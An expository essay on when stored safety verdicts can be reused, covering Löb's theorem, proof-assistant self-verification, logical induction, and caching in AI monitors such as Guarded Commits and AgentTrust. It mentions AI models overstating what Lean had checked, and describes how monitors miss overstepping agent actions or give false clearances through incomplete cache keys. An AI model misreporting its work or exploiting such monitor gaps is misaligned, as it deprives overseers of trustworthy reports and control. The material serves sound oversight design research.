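Fallenstein's parable in *Naturalistic trust among AIs* explains why a chain of trust should be finite. A young mathematician cites a surprising theorem. She has no proof, but she has established that her thesis advisor reasons exactly as she does and has proved it. The advisor relied on her own advisor in the same way, and so on back through an infinite past. Everyone in the chain claims to have proved the theorem, but nobody has. Fallenstein concludes that something must decrease along the chain, so that after finitely many links it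 reaches someone who did the proof. A reader proposes a practical version in a comment, in which somebody demands the proof itself every so many links.

### Paying for the step with a stronger assumption

Some proof assistants have been used to verify logics nearly as strong as their own. In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, Harrison reports using HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. The model leaves out the rules for introducing definitions. Gödel's and Löb's theorems allow this because the logic being verified differs slightly from the logic used to verify it. Harrison either removes the axiom of infinity from the first or adds an axiom to the second.

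Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, go further and obtain the step □P → P for chosen statements, in a related proof assistant called HOL4. They proceed as follows:

1. They describe the logic HOL inside HOL, which gives an inner copy and an outer original.
2. They use an earlier theorem that whatever the inner copy proves is true in all of its models. A model is a collection of objects for the copy's sentences to describe.
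3. They build one model in which the chosen statement means the same as it does outside.
4. If the inner copy proves the statement, it is true in that model, and therefore true outside.

Building the model requires assuming that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists, an infinite size so large that ordinary set theory, if consistent, cannot prove there is one. The outer logic may use this assumption, but the proofs it accepts from the inner copy may not. In general, to accept proofs that assume *n* such cardinals, the outer logic must assume *n* + 1.

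Fallenstein and Kumar's application is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file and can replace itself with an updated version. An update may also change the mechanism that checks later updates. For every number *t*, the supplier of a new version has to prove that if there are *t* nested cardinals, the version and its successors will behave safely for *t* updates. Each update uses up one cardinal but also leaves one fewer update to cover, so the same form of proof works for every generation. Fallenstein and Kumar call this technique model polymorphism. It still requires assuming an unlimited supply of cardinals at the start. Set theorists routinely study such assumptions, but an operator could not find out by experiment whether one is true.

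### Trusting the engine instead of the logic

Proof assistants routinely reuse theorems without proving □P → P. In LCF, a stored theorem P can serve directly as a premise, so the next proof never has to get from "I proved P" to P. The people who built the program have satisfied themselves that it works, and they don't need to prove this within its logic.

Weaver considers a similar change for machines that need a proof before they may act. The designer lets each of P, □P, □□P and so on license an action, but adds no rule for deriving P from □P. This solves the Notebook Problem for practical purposes, but it fails when the machine proves "P or □P" without proving either half separately, although either half would have licensed the action. It also fails when another prover reports that one of P, □P, □□P and so on holds but doesn't say which. *Naturalistic trust among AIs* explains that a machine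 can use a display that shows P with the number 1584, but not one that shows P alone. Anyone who relies on that display must show at least 1585, so following the numbers back leads to whoever proved P.

To handle such cases, Weaver introduces a predicate, "assertible", for statements that have a perfect rational justification. His system can prove that all its theorems are assertible. But it has no axiom that whatever is assertible is true, and adding one would produce a contradiction. So the designer must still decide, outside the system, whether being assertible is enough to justify acting on a statement.

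*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* proposes that an agent should believe, outside its logic L, that proofs in L lead to truths. It could then accept such proofs from any source. A reply objects that L plus this belief forms a new system, L′, and that the agent has no grounds for trusting other agents that use L′. This objection is less serious for a notebook if every entry records a proof in L. But entries that depend on older entries the agent accepted on trust belong to L′, so the objection applies again.

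The theorem prover Milawa can replace its own checker without adding assumptions. *The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes how Milawa starts from a small kernel, A. Before a faster checker, B, takes over, A checks a proof that every statement B accepts also has a proof that A would accept. B then does the same for its successor, C, and the series ends in a full theorem prover. Löb's theorem doesn't forbid this because A only has to prove that B adds no new theorems, and never has to prove that its own theorems are true.

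Trust in Milawa doesn't weaken from one generation to the next, but the last checker is only as sound as checker A. Davis and Myreen therefore examine A from outside, using the stronger logic of HOL4 to prove that Milawa is sound down to the machine code that runs it. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a looser rule for a future system, under which a new checker could prove more than the old one if somebody first proved the new one sound. That would again require their stronger assumptions.

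### Reasoners that deal in probabilities

A reasoner that assigns probabilities can have a kind of self-trust that a prover can't. In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and colleagues construct an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them daily as more proofs come in. The algorithm treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount.

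In the long run, the algorithm's estimate of a quantity today comes to match the estimate it expects to give on a chosen later day. If it expected to raise the estimate tomorrow, a trader could profit by buying today and selling tomorrow, and that trading would remove the difference. The self-trust theorem is roughly that the algorithm's current probability for a statement, conditional on its later probability for that statement being above *p*, is at least about *p*.

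The word "about" is necessary because a sentence can refer to its own later probability. An example is "on that later day, the algorithm will give this sentence a probability below one half". If the later probability is above one half, the sentence is false, and anyone who knows the exact number should reject it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) therefore states self-trust with only limited-precision access to the later probability.

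The theorem is of limited help with old notes because it holds in the limit, with no useful guarantee about any particular day, and the algorithm is far too slow to run in practice. The theorem also concerns a later self that has thought for longer, not the earlier self that wrote the note. Since the earlier self had thought less, the main reason to use its note is to save work.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses estimators that update on arguments weaker than proofs. If such an estimator trusted itself, it would change its estimate on learning that a good argument exists, even without seeing the argument. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to rule this out, but nobody yet knows enough about how these estimators would work to investigate this kind of self-trust properly.

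Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to probabilistic reasoning. They sketch proofs that certain agents would not want to modify themselves, but acknowledge that one proof rests on "a bold and unjustifiable assumption that [the agent] believes its own decisions are good". Demski writes in *Seeking collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach through Löb's theorem because the probabilistic results look strong enough. In *What comes with cheap math*, he describes unfinished work, done with AI models, on when one logical inductor can justifiably trust another. He asked the models to verify everything in Lean, but several times found big gaps between what they claimed and what Lean had checked.

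### Remembered proofs in philosophy

People face the same problem whenever a proof is too long to hold in mind at once. In his *Rules for the Direction of the Mind*, written in the 1620s, Descartes noted that by the end of a long deduction, the thinker only remembers having been sure of the beginning. In effect, Descartes recommended keeping the proof and rechecking it, by running through the steps repeatedly until the mind passes from first to last so quickly that it hardly relies on memory.

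In the *Meditations* (1641), Descartes answered that God exists and is no deceiver, so a person may rely on conclusions they remember having perceived clearly. Antoine Arnauld objected that Descartes needed clear perception to prove God's existence. Descartes replied that only remembered conclusions need the guarantee, and that nobody can doubt a proof while attending to it. But the proof of God is also only remembered once a person stops attending to it, and then it seems to need the guarantee it was meant to provide.

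Tyler Burge's *Content Preservation* (1993) argues that memory adds no premise to a long proof. It argues instead that memory preserves earlier conclusions together with their justification, and that the thinker may rely on them unless there is reason for doubt. Roderick Chisholm had argued that someone who relies on memory in such a proof uses premises about what they happen to remember, so the conclusion is no longer purely a matter of reason. LCF treats a stored theorem much as Burge treats a remembered result.

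Preservation helps only if there was a justification to preserve. In an example from Alvin Goldman's *Internalism Exposed* (1999), a woman read about the health benefits of broccoli in a respected newspaper and has since forgotten where. Had she read it in an unreliable tabloid, she would now remember it with the same confidence, but without justification. A cache entry marked "safe" without provenance has the same problem, because a careful judgment and a careless one leave the same mark. Jennifer Lackey (2005) adds that preservation does not fully explain how memory justifies beliefs, because a remembered belief can become better justified than it was at the start if someone had good reason to doubt it when they formed it and that reason later disappears.

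Gilbert Harman argues in *Change in View* (1986) that people would clutter their minds if they kept the evidence for everything they believe, so they may reasonably hold on to a belief until they have positive grounds for thinking that it rested on bad reasons. But people who have forgotten their evidence may not recognise those grounds. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) told people in experiments that they were good or bad at distinguishing real suicide notes from fake ones. Many kept that view of themselves after the experimenters explained that the scores were invented. Harman's defence of keeping beliefs without their evidence is much weaker for a computer, which can easily store a list of the evidence behind each verdict.

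### The argument applied to a learned overseer

A language model is not a formal theory, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply to it directly. Reading □P as "the monitor judges that P" shows which of the theorem's premises fail.

Necessitation would then require the monitor to recognise each of its own judgments. A model that answers differently on different runs may well deny having cleared a change that it cleared yesterday, though a log can supply the missing fact without the model's help. Distribution would require the monitor to draw every conclusion that follows from what it accepts. Real models fall short of that, and one may accept that a script calls a deletion tool and that any script calling this tool is dangerous, yet still clear the script. Introspection is doubtful for the same reason as necessitation. Only the self-referential sentence is easy to provide, since anyone can add the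 comment "if the monitor clears this change, it is safe" to a piece of code.

The theorem thus doesn't apply to the monitor, but only because the monitor reasons too badly to meet its conditions. A more consistent model would come closer to meeting them, and the theorem would apply if that model treated each of its own clearances as proof.

The most important premise is line 1, the claim that whatever the monitor clears is safe. That claim is false for a learned overseer. Anthropic's monitor, for example, missed 17% of overstepping actions. The operator instead needs to know how often clearances of a given kind are wrong, and somebody has to measure this by comparing the monitor's old clearances with the results of independent review.

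The monitor cannot get that number by rereading its verdicts and judging them sound. Whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again, and a monitor with bad judgment could rate its own verdicts as highly reliable, just as an inconsistent theory proves its own soundness.

A track record is a weaker basis for reuse than a proof because it covers only the kinds of cases that reviewers examined, and an attacker will look for other kinds. It also doesn't carry over automatically to a new version of the model. Milawa's A can prove that B accepts nothing new, but an operator who replaces one language model with another can only run both on old cases and check whether the new one clears anything that the old one rightly blocked.

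A monitor that caches learned verdicts can easily repeat the thesis advisors' mistake. Suppose it clears a change because it closely resembles one that it cleared last month, and stores the result as a new clearance. Next month it relies on that entry to clear a third change. If each comparison has an independent 2% chance of overlooking a dangerous difference, ten in a row will all avoid that error only about 82% of the time. Yet the last entry looks the same as one from a full review. The cache should therefore record whether each verdict came from a fresh judgment or from reuse, and the monitor should compare new requests only with changes it judged afresh, so that every clearance is at most one comparison away from a full review.

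## Whether the stored verdict is about the same thing

To reuse last week's clearance, the monitor computes a key for the new request and looks for a stored entry with the same key. If it finds one, it applies the old verdict to the new request, even if something outside the key has changed.

### The condition on the key

Let *s* be the whole situation that the monitor has to judge, including the code change, the libraries it uses and what the user asked for. Let *V*(*s*) be the verdict for that situation and *k*(*s*) its key. Reuse is safe if the verdict is a function of the key:

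*V*(*s*) = *f*(*k*(*s*)) for every situation *s*

Two situations that need different verdicts must have different keys. For example, the condition fails if a change has the same key with the old library as with a new one that accepts dangerous file names, since the two cases need different verdicts.

In *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026) study a planning tool that caches a logical reasoner's answers. They prove that the tool gives the same results with and without the cache if the cache key determines the stored value.

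A language model doesn't fit this result exactly, because it can give different verdicts on identical input. No key determines its answer, and the cache keeps whichever verdict came first. *ProofPaths* (2026), which describes a system that assesses students' reasoning, acknowledges that reusing a transcription from its cache keeps an earlier model output, which a fresh call might not reproduce.

Safe reuse also requires that *V* be the correct verdict and that the key cover everything that affects safety, even if the monitor never read it. Suppose the monitor reads only the text of the change, not the library. If *V* is the monitor's own verdict, it depends on the text alone, so a key made from the text satisfies the condition. The cache then returns the same verdict the monitor would reach if it ran again, but that verdict may be wrong for the new library.

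*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) states the condition in this stronger form, for a guard that sees only part of the world and must accept or refuse an action. A sound guard accepts an action only if it would be acceptable in every possible world that matches what the guard sees. Such a guard can accept every acceptable case only if worlds that look the same to it always require the same decision.

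For the upload code, a guard that checks only the text of the change can't distinguish a library that rejects bad file names from one that doesn't. A sound guard would refuse in both cases. So a key with missing information doesn't have to cause false clearances, as long as the operator knows what is missing and has the monitor judge such cases from scratch.

Choosing what to include is hard even in theory. Alglave and Cousot prove that finding a smallest sufficient set of observations is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every instance. Their proof assumes a table of all the possible worlds, which nobody can write for a real software project.

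### Hashes, normalized text and similar meaning

The strictest way to compare two requests is by content hash, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a text. Changing one character changes the fingerprint, so only identical texts match.

A looser method first rewrites each text in a standard form. Bindschaedler and colleagues put the files of a code change in a fixed order and standardize the line endings. They keep spaces unless the approval policy declares them irrelevant for that type of file. In Python, for instance, indentation determines which lines belong to a condition. If the line that unpacks a file moves a few spaces to the left, it may no longer depend on the condition "if the file name is safe", but a program that ignored spaces would give both versions the same key.

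The loosest method compares meanings. A model turns each request into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that requests with similar meanings get similar lists. The cache then returns the verdict on the closest earlier request, if that request is close enough.

The table applies the three methods to the upload code, with a key that contains only the change itself.

| What differs from the cleared change | Hash | Normalized text | Similar meaning | Is reuse justified? |
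|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the line endings | No match | Match | Match | Yes |
| The line that checks file names is missing | No match | No match | Probably a match | No |
| Only the library version | Match | Match | Match | Not without checking the library |

All three methods fail on the library update because they compare only what is in the key, which doesn't include the library's version. Many projects already keep a file that lists the exact version of every library, and adding a hash of that file to the key would fix the problem. The monitor would then have to judge the change again after every library update, including the harmless ones.

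*ProofPaths* uses a fairly complete exact key, which combines the group of users who may see the result, the processing step and its version, fingerprints of all the inputs in order, and the settings. Where a step transcribes a document, the key also covers the model's revision, instructions and generation settings. The system encodes these fields so that the boundaries between them are kept. If it just joined them, "ab" followed by "c" would give the same key as "a" followed by "bc".

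A comparable key for a code monitor would contain the change, the library versions, the user's messages, and the monitor's own model and instructions. The user's messages differ in almost every session, so including them makes a match very unlikely, but the verdict often depends on what the user allowed.

Yang's AgentTrust normalizes disguised shell commands by rewriting them in plain form. It checks the original and every rewritten version, then keeps the most severe verdict. On 630 test actions, switching this step off raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.4% to 15.7%. Because the original is also checked, a bad rewriting can cause a needless block but can't clear a dangerous command. A cache that looks up only the normalized text lacks this protection. Since a wrong block usually does less harm than a false clearance, an operator could reuse "unsafe" verdicts on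 loose matches and "safe" verdicts only on strict ones.

Some similarity caches run more checks before reusing an answer. In *Beyond Query Similarity* (2026), a second model can compare the old and new requests and their contexts. *Grounded Cache Routing for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also checks whether both answers would rely on the same sources and whether the versions of those sources are valid.

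### When Guarded Commits reuses an approval

Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, Guarded Commits, is for irreversible actions such as merging an agent's code or publishing a translation. It stores each approval in a ledger, a record that programs can add to but not alter. Before the action runs, the component that holds the credential for it checks four things:

- The workflow passed through an approval step of the required kind.
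- The approval came under the same policy version and the same state of the ledger as the current run.
- The item about to go out is exactly the one that the approval covers.
- If the approval reuses an earlier decision, the reuse was valid.

An earlier decision is valid for reuse only if it passes three tests:

1. **Policy:** the same version of the approval policy governs both cases.
2. **Context:** the normalized keys match exactly.
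3. **Credentials:** the earlier reviewer had the authority that the new case requires, and a check shows that this authority still counts. For example, the system may look up whether anyone has revoked it.

If any test fails, a person reviews the case, so a missing or doubtful match adds work but never authorizes an action. For learned overseers, an operator could adapt the credentials test by asking whether they would still accept the model that gave the old verdict for this kind of decision.

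For code changes, the key consists of the repository, the policy version, the normalized change, and a fingerprint of the test results and automated code analysis. This key suits the upload code much better than the text alone, but it has no field for library versions. If the project's tests include an archive with a bad file name, the test will fail when the library no longer rejects such names, so the fingerprint will change and a person will look at the code again. If no test covers the danger, the results may be identical, and the old approval will then apply. The design relies on the approval policy to cover anything the key omits, and whoever writes that policy may overlook the library.

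A successful match creates a new approval record. The record contains fingerprints of the current context and of the item to be released, the policy version, the earlier decision's position in the ledger, the version of the normalizing program, and the result of the credentials check. The final component examines this record as if a person had just made the decision. If an engineer later discovers that the normalizing program treated different changes as equal, they can use the ledger to find the approvals that relied on it.

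A reused approval can't justify another reuse. Every new record has to refer directly to an original decision, made by a person or by an automatic rule that the policy permits. With exact keys, a chain of reuses would do little harm to the comparison itself, because if A equals B and B equals C, then A equals C. The rule matters more when matching by similarity, where each step can miss a difference. It also makes a bad approval easier to withdraw, since every reuse refers directly to the original.

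### Replaying 271,035 decisions

Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 decisions from three public collections to find out how often such reuse would occur. They filled the cache only with earlier decisions and compared each reused decision with the person's own decision in that case. The collections contain no proof of anyone's credentials, so the replay shows how often contexts recur but doesn't test the full procedure.

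| | Code changes by AI agents | Translations for Wikipedia | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 33,056 | 236,532 | 1,447 |
| Key, besides the policy version | Repository, test results, normalized change | Original passage, language pair | Preceding text, prompt template |
| Reviews avoided | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Disagreements, as a share of all decisions | 0.04% | 5.3% | 27.6% |
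| Disagreements, as a share of reused decisions | About 4% | About 32% | About 38% |

The last row is the number of disagreements divided by the number of reviews avoided. It measures the cache better than the overall rate does, because the overall rate includes decisions that a person made afresh, which can't count as disagreements. In the code collection, 99.1% of decisions were made afresh, which is why the overall rate is only 0.04%. The 4% is uncertain because it is based on only about 13 disagreements in 300 reuses.

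For translations and writing suggestions, the keys surely explain part of the disagreement. The translation key contains the original passage but not the machine's draft, which is what the person was reviewing. A reviewer should judge a good draft and a later bad one differently, but both have the same key. The writing key likewise contains the text before a suggestion but not the suggestion itself, so it can hardly determine whether the suggestion should be accepted.

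Some of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the reviewers. One translator may publish a draft that another would polish first, and a writer may reject a phrase today that they accepted yesterday. A longer key can't remove this kind of disagreement unless it also includes the person and their mood.

The replay doesn't separate the two causes. Repeating it with the draft or the suggestion in the key would help, because any remaining disagreement would have to come from the reviewers or from something else missing from the key. When the cache and the person disagree, the person may be the one who made the mistake.

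The rates also need a baseline. Suppose reviewers approved 80% of all drafts and edited the other 20%. Two decisions picked at random would differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2). A cache with a disagreement rate of 32% would do no better than copying the decision on an unrelated draft.

Bindschaedler and colleagues also tried automatic rules, which work like very coarse keys. One rule skipped review for code changes that touched only documentation and passed certain checks. It raised the share of reviews avoided from 0.9% to 8.5%, while overall disagreement stayed at about 0.1%. Another rule skipped review for short, low-risk translations that passed checks of terminology and structure. It avoided a further 8.2% of reviews, but people had decided differently from the rule in about 63% of those cases.

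The translation rule didn't check whether the text read well. A keyword search through the disagreements found 1,768 cases in which people had smoothed clumsy wording. Bindschaedler and colleagues could trace the extra disagreement to this one rule because each record in the ledger names the key or rule behind it.

The 0.9% is discouraging for an overseer of coding agents. The code key had the lowest disagreement of the three, but it matched so rarely that the cache saved almost no work. Single commands, such as one that runs a project's tests, probably recur far more often than whole code changes.

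### AgentTrust's stored verdicts

AgentTrust judges actions at that level. Handwritten rules handle the clear cases, and a language model judges the ambiguous ones. In the first version, the cache key is a hash of the action and its context, which is the session up to that point. As Yang describes it, the hash doesn't cover the judging model or its instructions, so after a model upgrade the cache could still return the old model's verdicts until they expire.

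The context grows with every step, so an exact match within a session is rare. Yang therefore added a shortcut. If less than a fifth of the context has changed and all the changes are at the end, the model reads only the new text and a summary of its previous verdict, and is instructed not to analyze the earlier part again. Otherwise, it reads the whole context.

Yang tested the shortcut on 100 simulated sessions of 50 steps each. It applied to 89% of the steps and cut the amount of text to read by about 87%. There were no exact matches, because the simulation made every step unique. The test didn't call a language model, so it measured the savings but not whether the verdicts would be correct.

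Relying on a stored verdict can miss a danger that only shows when old and new text are read together. Suppose the user mentions early on that the project must keep the old library, because newer versions accept file names that point outside the upload folder. Twenty steps later, the agent proposes updating the library. A model that reads the whole session can connect the warning to the proposal, but one that sees only the proposal and a note that the previous action was safe may well approve it. The note leaves out the warning because it had no bearing on the previous action.

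Errors can also build up. The simulation had nearly eight shortened judgments for every full one, and each shortened judgment relied on a summary of the verdict before it. AgentTrust then stores the shortened judgment's result under the same kind of key as a full judgment. The rule in Guarded Commits against reusing an approval that was itself reused would stop such a chain after one step.

For the second version, Yang examined whether a cache could match actions by similarity. The answer depends on the kind of danger. A command that deletes everything on a disk is dangerous whatever the reason for it, so a fixed rule can judge it from its text alone. Reading a password from a company's servers may be ordinary debugging or theft, and because the command can be identical in both cases, no cache key made from the command alone can distinguish them.

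Yang tested whether writing more rules would help. Adding rules for cloud services and related tools raised accuracy on 189 realistic actions from 48% to 56%. Accuracy didn't change for actions involving databases, software packages or system monitoring, where the verdict usually depends on intent.

On 98 such actions, the similarity cache reused the verdict on the most similar earlier action and was right about 58% of the time, roughly what one would get by always giving the most common verdict. The closest match to a harmful action was often its harmless counterpart. Neither measuring similarity with a neural network nor accepting only very close matches helped, and no cutoff brought accuracy to 95%.

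Yang then let a language model judge every action and showed it similar past cases as advice.

| What the judge sees besides the new action | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| No past cases | 70% |
| Past cases with one judge's verdicts | 72% |
| Past cases with the correct verdicts | 79% |
| Past cases on which two judges agreed | 84% |

A single judge's verdicts helped little, because about 30% of them were wrong. In one category they lowered accuracy from 81% to 78%. The two judges, both Anthropic models, agreed on 62% of the cases, and 97% of those verdicts were right. Adding only the cases they agreed on to the memory gave the best result.

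Oddly, cases on which two judges agreed were better guides than cases with the correct verdicts. The difference is only about five actions and may be due to chance, or the judges may have tended to agree on clearer examples. The whole gain from 70% to 84% is about 13 actions, and it comes from a single-author replay study with a curated set of actions and only one pair of judges.

Whether a stored verdict is about the same thing matters less when the judge uses old verdicts as advice. If the memory supplies a harmless case that closely resembles a harmful new action, the judge can still notice the difference, whereas a cache would return "safe". But the judge has to read the old cases as well as every new action, so this kind of memory can improve verdicts without reducing the work of judging.

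### What identifies a model

An overseer may also have to judge a whole model, for instance before a company releases it. An obvious key for the stored verdict is a hash of the model's weights, the numbers that training produces. This key can be stricter than necessary, because the hash changes when the company stores the weights at lower precision to run the model on cheaper hardware, even if the model behaves almost the same.

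The more serious problem is that the hash covers only the weights. A model in use also has a system prompt, which gives it standing instructions, and often tools for searching, running code or sending messages. It runs inside a scaffold, the software that controls what the model reads and carries out its actions. An overseer might clear a coding agent that can only read and edit files. If the operator then gives the agent a tool for publishing software, the hash stays the same, but the agent can now do harm that the overseer never considered.

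*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares six models on largely the same questions, asked directly and through three scaffolds, and argues that safety may not carry over from one configuration to another. It cites Rosser and Foerster, who improved safety 79.4% by searching for better ways to combine several agents, and a study of 750 tasks in physical or simulated surroundings, in which the agent's design affected safety more than the choice of model.

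*Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Many safety tests give a bare model short questions, whereas a model inside an agent receives far longer and more complicated inputs. The paper describes its arguments and evidence as preliminary and the question as open.

Some results suggest the opposite. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) kept the model, its settings and the tasks fixed and changed only the scaffold, including its system prompt and tools. The model's performance on software tasks carried over well. But this tested ability, and a model that can fix a bug in any scaffold won't necessarily refuse a harmful request in all of them.

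An overseer could store different kinds of findings under different keys. If a model has written a working attack program in one scaffold, that ability belongs to the weights, and the finding can be stored under their hash alone. The key for a clearance should also cover the system prompt, the tools and their versions, the scaffold's code and the generation settings, because a different prompt or a new tool may bring out behavior that the test didn't.

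Outsiders often can't fill in even the first of these fields. The experiments in *Beyond Query Similarity* used a DeepSeek model through an online service that didn't disclose exactly which weights it was running. An approval tied only to a model's name carries over to any weights later served under that name. The cryptographic proofs that an answer came from particular weights could provide the missing identification, if providers offered them.

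With a complete key, every edit to the system prompt also creates a new subject, and a team may edit its prompt every week. To justify leaving the prompt out of the key, the operator could run the safety tests with many different prompts and see whether the verdict ever changes. If it doesn't, small edits of the same kind are probably harmless. The result would be much weaker evidence about a prompt written to make the model misbehave.

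## When a change makes a stored verdict invalid

With a complete key, every library update forces a fresh judgment, even an update that only corrects a spelling mistake. To keep more of its old verdicts, an overseer has to work out which ones a change affects.

| What changes | Example with the upload code | Old verdicts at risk |
|---|---|---|
| The subject | The agent edits the lines that check file names | Verdicts on that code and on whatever relies on it |
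| Its surroundings | The library stops rejecting links | Verdicts that relied on the library |
| The standard | The company bans links in uploads | "Safe" verdicts on code that accepts links |
| The checker | The operator replaces the monitor's model, or someone finds a bug in a proof checker | Everything that only the old checker vouched for |

If the standard becomes stricter, only the stored "safe" verdicts need rechecking, because a stricter rule can't make an unsafe change safe. If it becomes more lenient, only the "unsafe" verdicts do. Verdicts overturned by a new standard weren't mistakes when the monitor gave them, so an operator should not count them as monitor errors. A bug in the checker is different, because verdicts that looked sound may have been wrong when they were given.

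### Re-verifying only what an edit affects

Program verifiers can determine quite precisely which verdicts an edit affects. *Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2015) describes the cache used by the editor for Dafny, a programming language in which programmers state what each procedure must do and a verifier tries to prove that it does. The verifier runs in the background while the programmer types, so without a cache it would keep repeating the same proofs.

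The cache depends on each procedure's contract, which states what must be true before the procedure runs and what the procedure guarantees afterwards. Suppose a procedure *save* calls *unpack*, whose contract guarantees that it never writes outside the upload folder. When the verifier checks *save*, it uses this guarantee and ignores the code inside *unpack*. It proves separately that *unpack* meets the guarantee.

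The program's call graph, the record of which procedures call which, then determines what to check again:

1. Dafny computes a hash of every contract, every procedure body and every definition that the contracts use. Comments and spacing don't affect it.
2. The verifier combines each hash with those of the things it directly depends on. The combined hash therefore changes when anything relevant further down changes.
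3. After an edit, the verifier reuses the result for every procedure body whose combined hash is the same as before.

If a programmer rewrites the body of *unpack*, the verifier has to check only *unpack*. If the programmer changes the contract of *unpack*, the verifier also has to check every procedure that calls it. A change to a shared definition, such as what counts as "outside the folder", can affect procedures many calls away.

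This reuse is sound because the combined hash covers everything the proof could have used. If the hash hasn't changed, the verifier would be repeating the same check, so the old result still applies (apart from the remote chance that two different texts have the same hash). But the result for *save* only means that *save* works if *unpack* meets its specification. If the new *unpack* doesn't, the cached result for *save* is still correct, but the program is unsafe. An overseer may clear the program only if every part has a valid result.

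Leino and Wüstholz also reuse results within a procedure, which requires knowing the control flow, the order in which statements can run. The hash of each check covers the statement itself and every statement that can run before it, so an edit in one branch of a conditional doesn't invalidate the results for checks in the other branch. Some of those earlier statements don't affect the check, but including them all takes less work than identifying the ones that do, and at worst it causes an unnecessary proof.

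A changed contract needs more care. Suppose a procedure used to guarantee a result of at least 0 and now guarantees at least 1. After each call, the system adds a marker that is true if the result meets the old guarantee. Whenever the marker is true, the verifier may skip every later check that passed before. Any number that is at least 1 is also at least 0, so the marker is always true and the verifier skips them all. If the new guarantee were weaker, say at least −1, the verifier would have to prove the later checks again only for results below 0. If a definition in the old guarantee has changed, so that the system can no longer express that guarantee, it sets the marker to false and the verifier proves everything after the call again. Leino and Wüstholz give no formal proof that the whole scheme is sound, but their rules require another check in doubtful cases.

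The cache was tested on eight recorded sessions of expert programming, each with up to 255 versions of a program. For many sessions, reusing results for whole procedures cut the running time by more than a factor of ten. Reusing results for individual checks saved a further 17% on average and 42% in the best session. After one edit to a widely used function, the verifier had to re-examine 11 procedure bodies, but reusing individual results marked 400 of their 971 checks as already proved, and the time fell from 28 seconds to 14. An early version of the cache invalidated far too many results, because small edits changed the automatically generated names of helper variables, which changed the hashes.

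An operator could split a language model's review in the same way, asking in one request whether the upload code is safe if the library rejects dangerous files, and in another whether this version of the library does so. After a library update, only the second question needs a new answer. But unlike a verifier, which uses only the contract, a model may recall how the old library behaved and rely on that without mentioning it. Hiding the library's name from the model would help somewhat.

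### Storing a belief with its reasons

Truth maintenance systems are an older and more general method of invalidation. Jon Doyle described the first well-known one in 1979. It runs alongside a reasoning program and stores each of the program's beliefs with the reasons for it. A belief is "in" if at least one of its reasons holds and "out" otherwise. When a reason fails, the system withdraws the beliefs that have no other reason that holds, then rechecks the beliefs that depended on those.

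Suppose the overseer believes the upload code is safe because the library rejects both bad file names and links. This reason depends on both parts, so it fails if the library stops rejecting links. If the code also runs in a sandbox that blocks all writing outside the folder, the overseer has a second reason and can keep the belief. Otherwise it should drop the belief, but it shouldn't conclude that the code is unsafe, because it has no reason to believe that either. A cache that stores only "safe" or "unsafe" therefore needs a third state for code with no valid reason for either verdict.

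Doyle also allowed a reason to depend on the absence of a belief. A monitor might clear the code because nobody has reported a vulnerability in the library. Once somebody reports one, the clearance no longer holds. If a file turns up outside the folder when the stored beliefs rule this out, Doyle's system traces the contradiction back to the assumptions behind it and withdraws one of them. The system also rejects circular support, so it can't count two changes as safe only because each resembles the other.

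Johan de Kleer's assumption-based system of 1986 labels each belief with every smallest set of assumptions that can support it. The label for the upload code would contain two sets, {rejects names, rejects links} and {sandbox}. Doyle's system keeps one set of current beliefs and revises it when something changes, while de Kleer's can answer questions about the old library and the new one without any revision, which suits a team that runs both. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of assumptions.

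Leino and Wüstholz see their cache as a truth maintenance system in spirit, but it stores earlier versions of the program rather than the reasons for each fact. This works because the verifier's inputs are known exactly. A language model's inputs are also known, but we don't know which of them affected its verdict. If the monitor's stored reason mentions only file names, a truth maintenance system will keep the clearance even when the library starts accepting links.

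### An assumption that fell in October 2026

Theoretical computer scientists recently had to make a withdrawal of this kind on a large scale. 3-SAT is the problem that SAT solvers tackle, limited to conditions that join at most three statements with "or". In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* statements, where *c* is a fixed number above zero. Nobody could prove it, but researchers used it to show that many other problems are hard.

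In late October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that takes roughly 2^(*n* log log *n* / √log *n*) steps, where the exponent grows slightly more slowly than *n*. The algorithm refutes the hypothesis and a stronger version called SETH. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and both companies supplied proofs in Lean.

Lance Fortnow stresses in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that the refutation doesn't make the old results false. It removes one reason to believe them, though some may have other support.

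| Stored result | What it rested on | Status now |
|---|---|---|
| Finding *k* points in a network that are all linked to each other takes about *n*^*k* steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent | ETH | Withdrawn, though a weaker bound has other support |
| The orthogonal vectors problem can't be solved much faster than by comparing every pair | SETH | Withdrawn for ordinary computers |
| The best known algorithm for the traveling salesman problem takes roughly 2^*n* steps | Nothing; it describes existing algorithms | Unchanged, because translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many statements for the new algorithm to help |
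| Lower bounds for orthogonal vectors on circuits of constant depth | Nothing; the proof needs no hypothesis | Unchanged |

The last row comes from *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), which cites the refutations as a reason to value results that don't depend on hypotheses. Such results exist only for restricted kinds of computation, because nobody knows how to prove similar bounds for computers in general.

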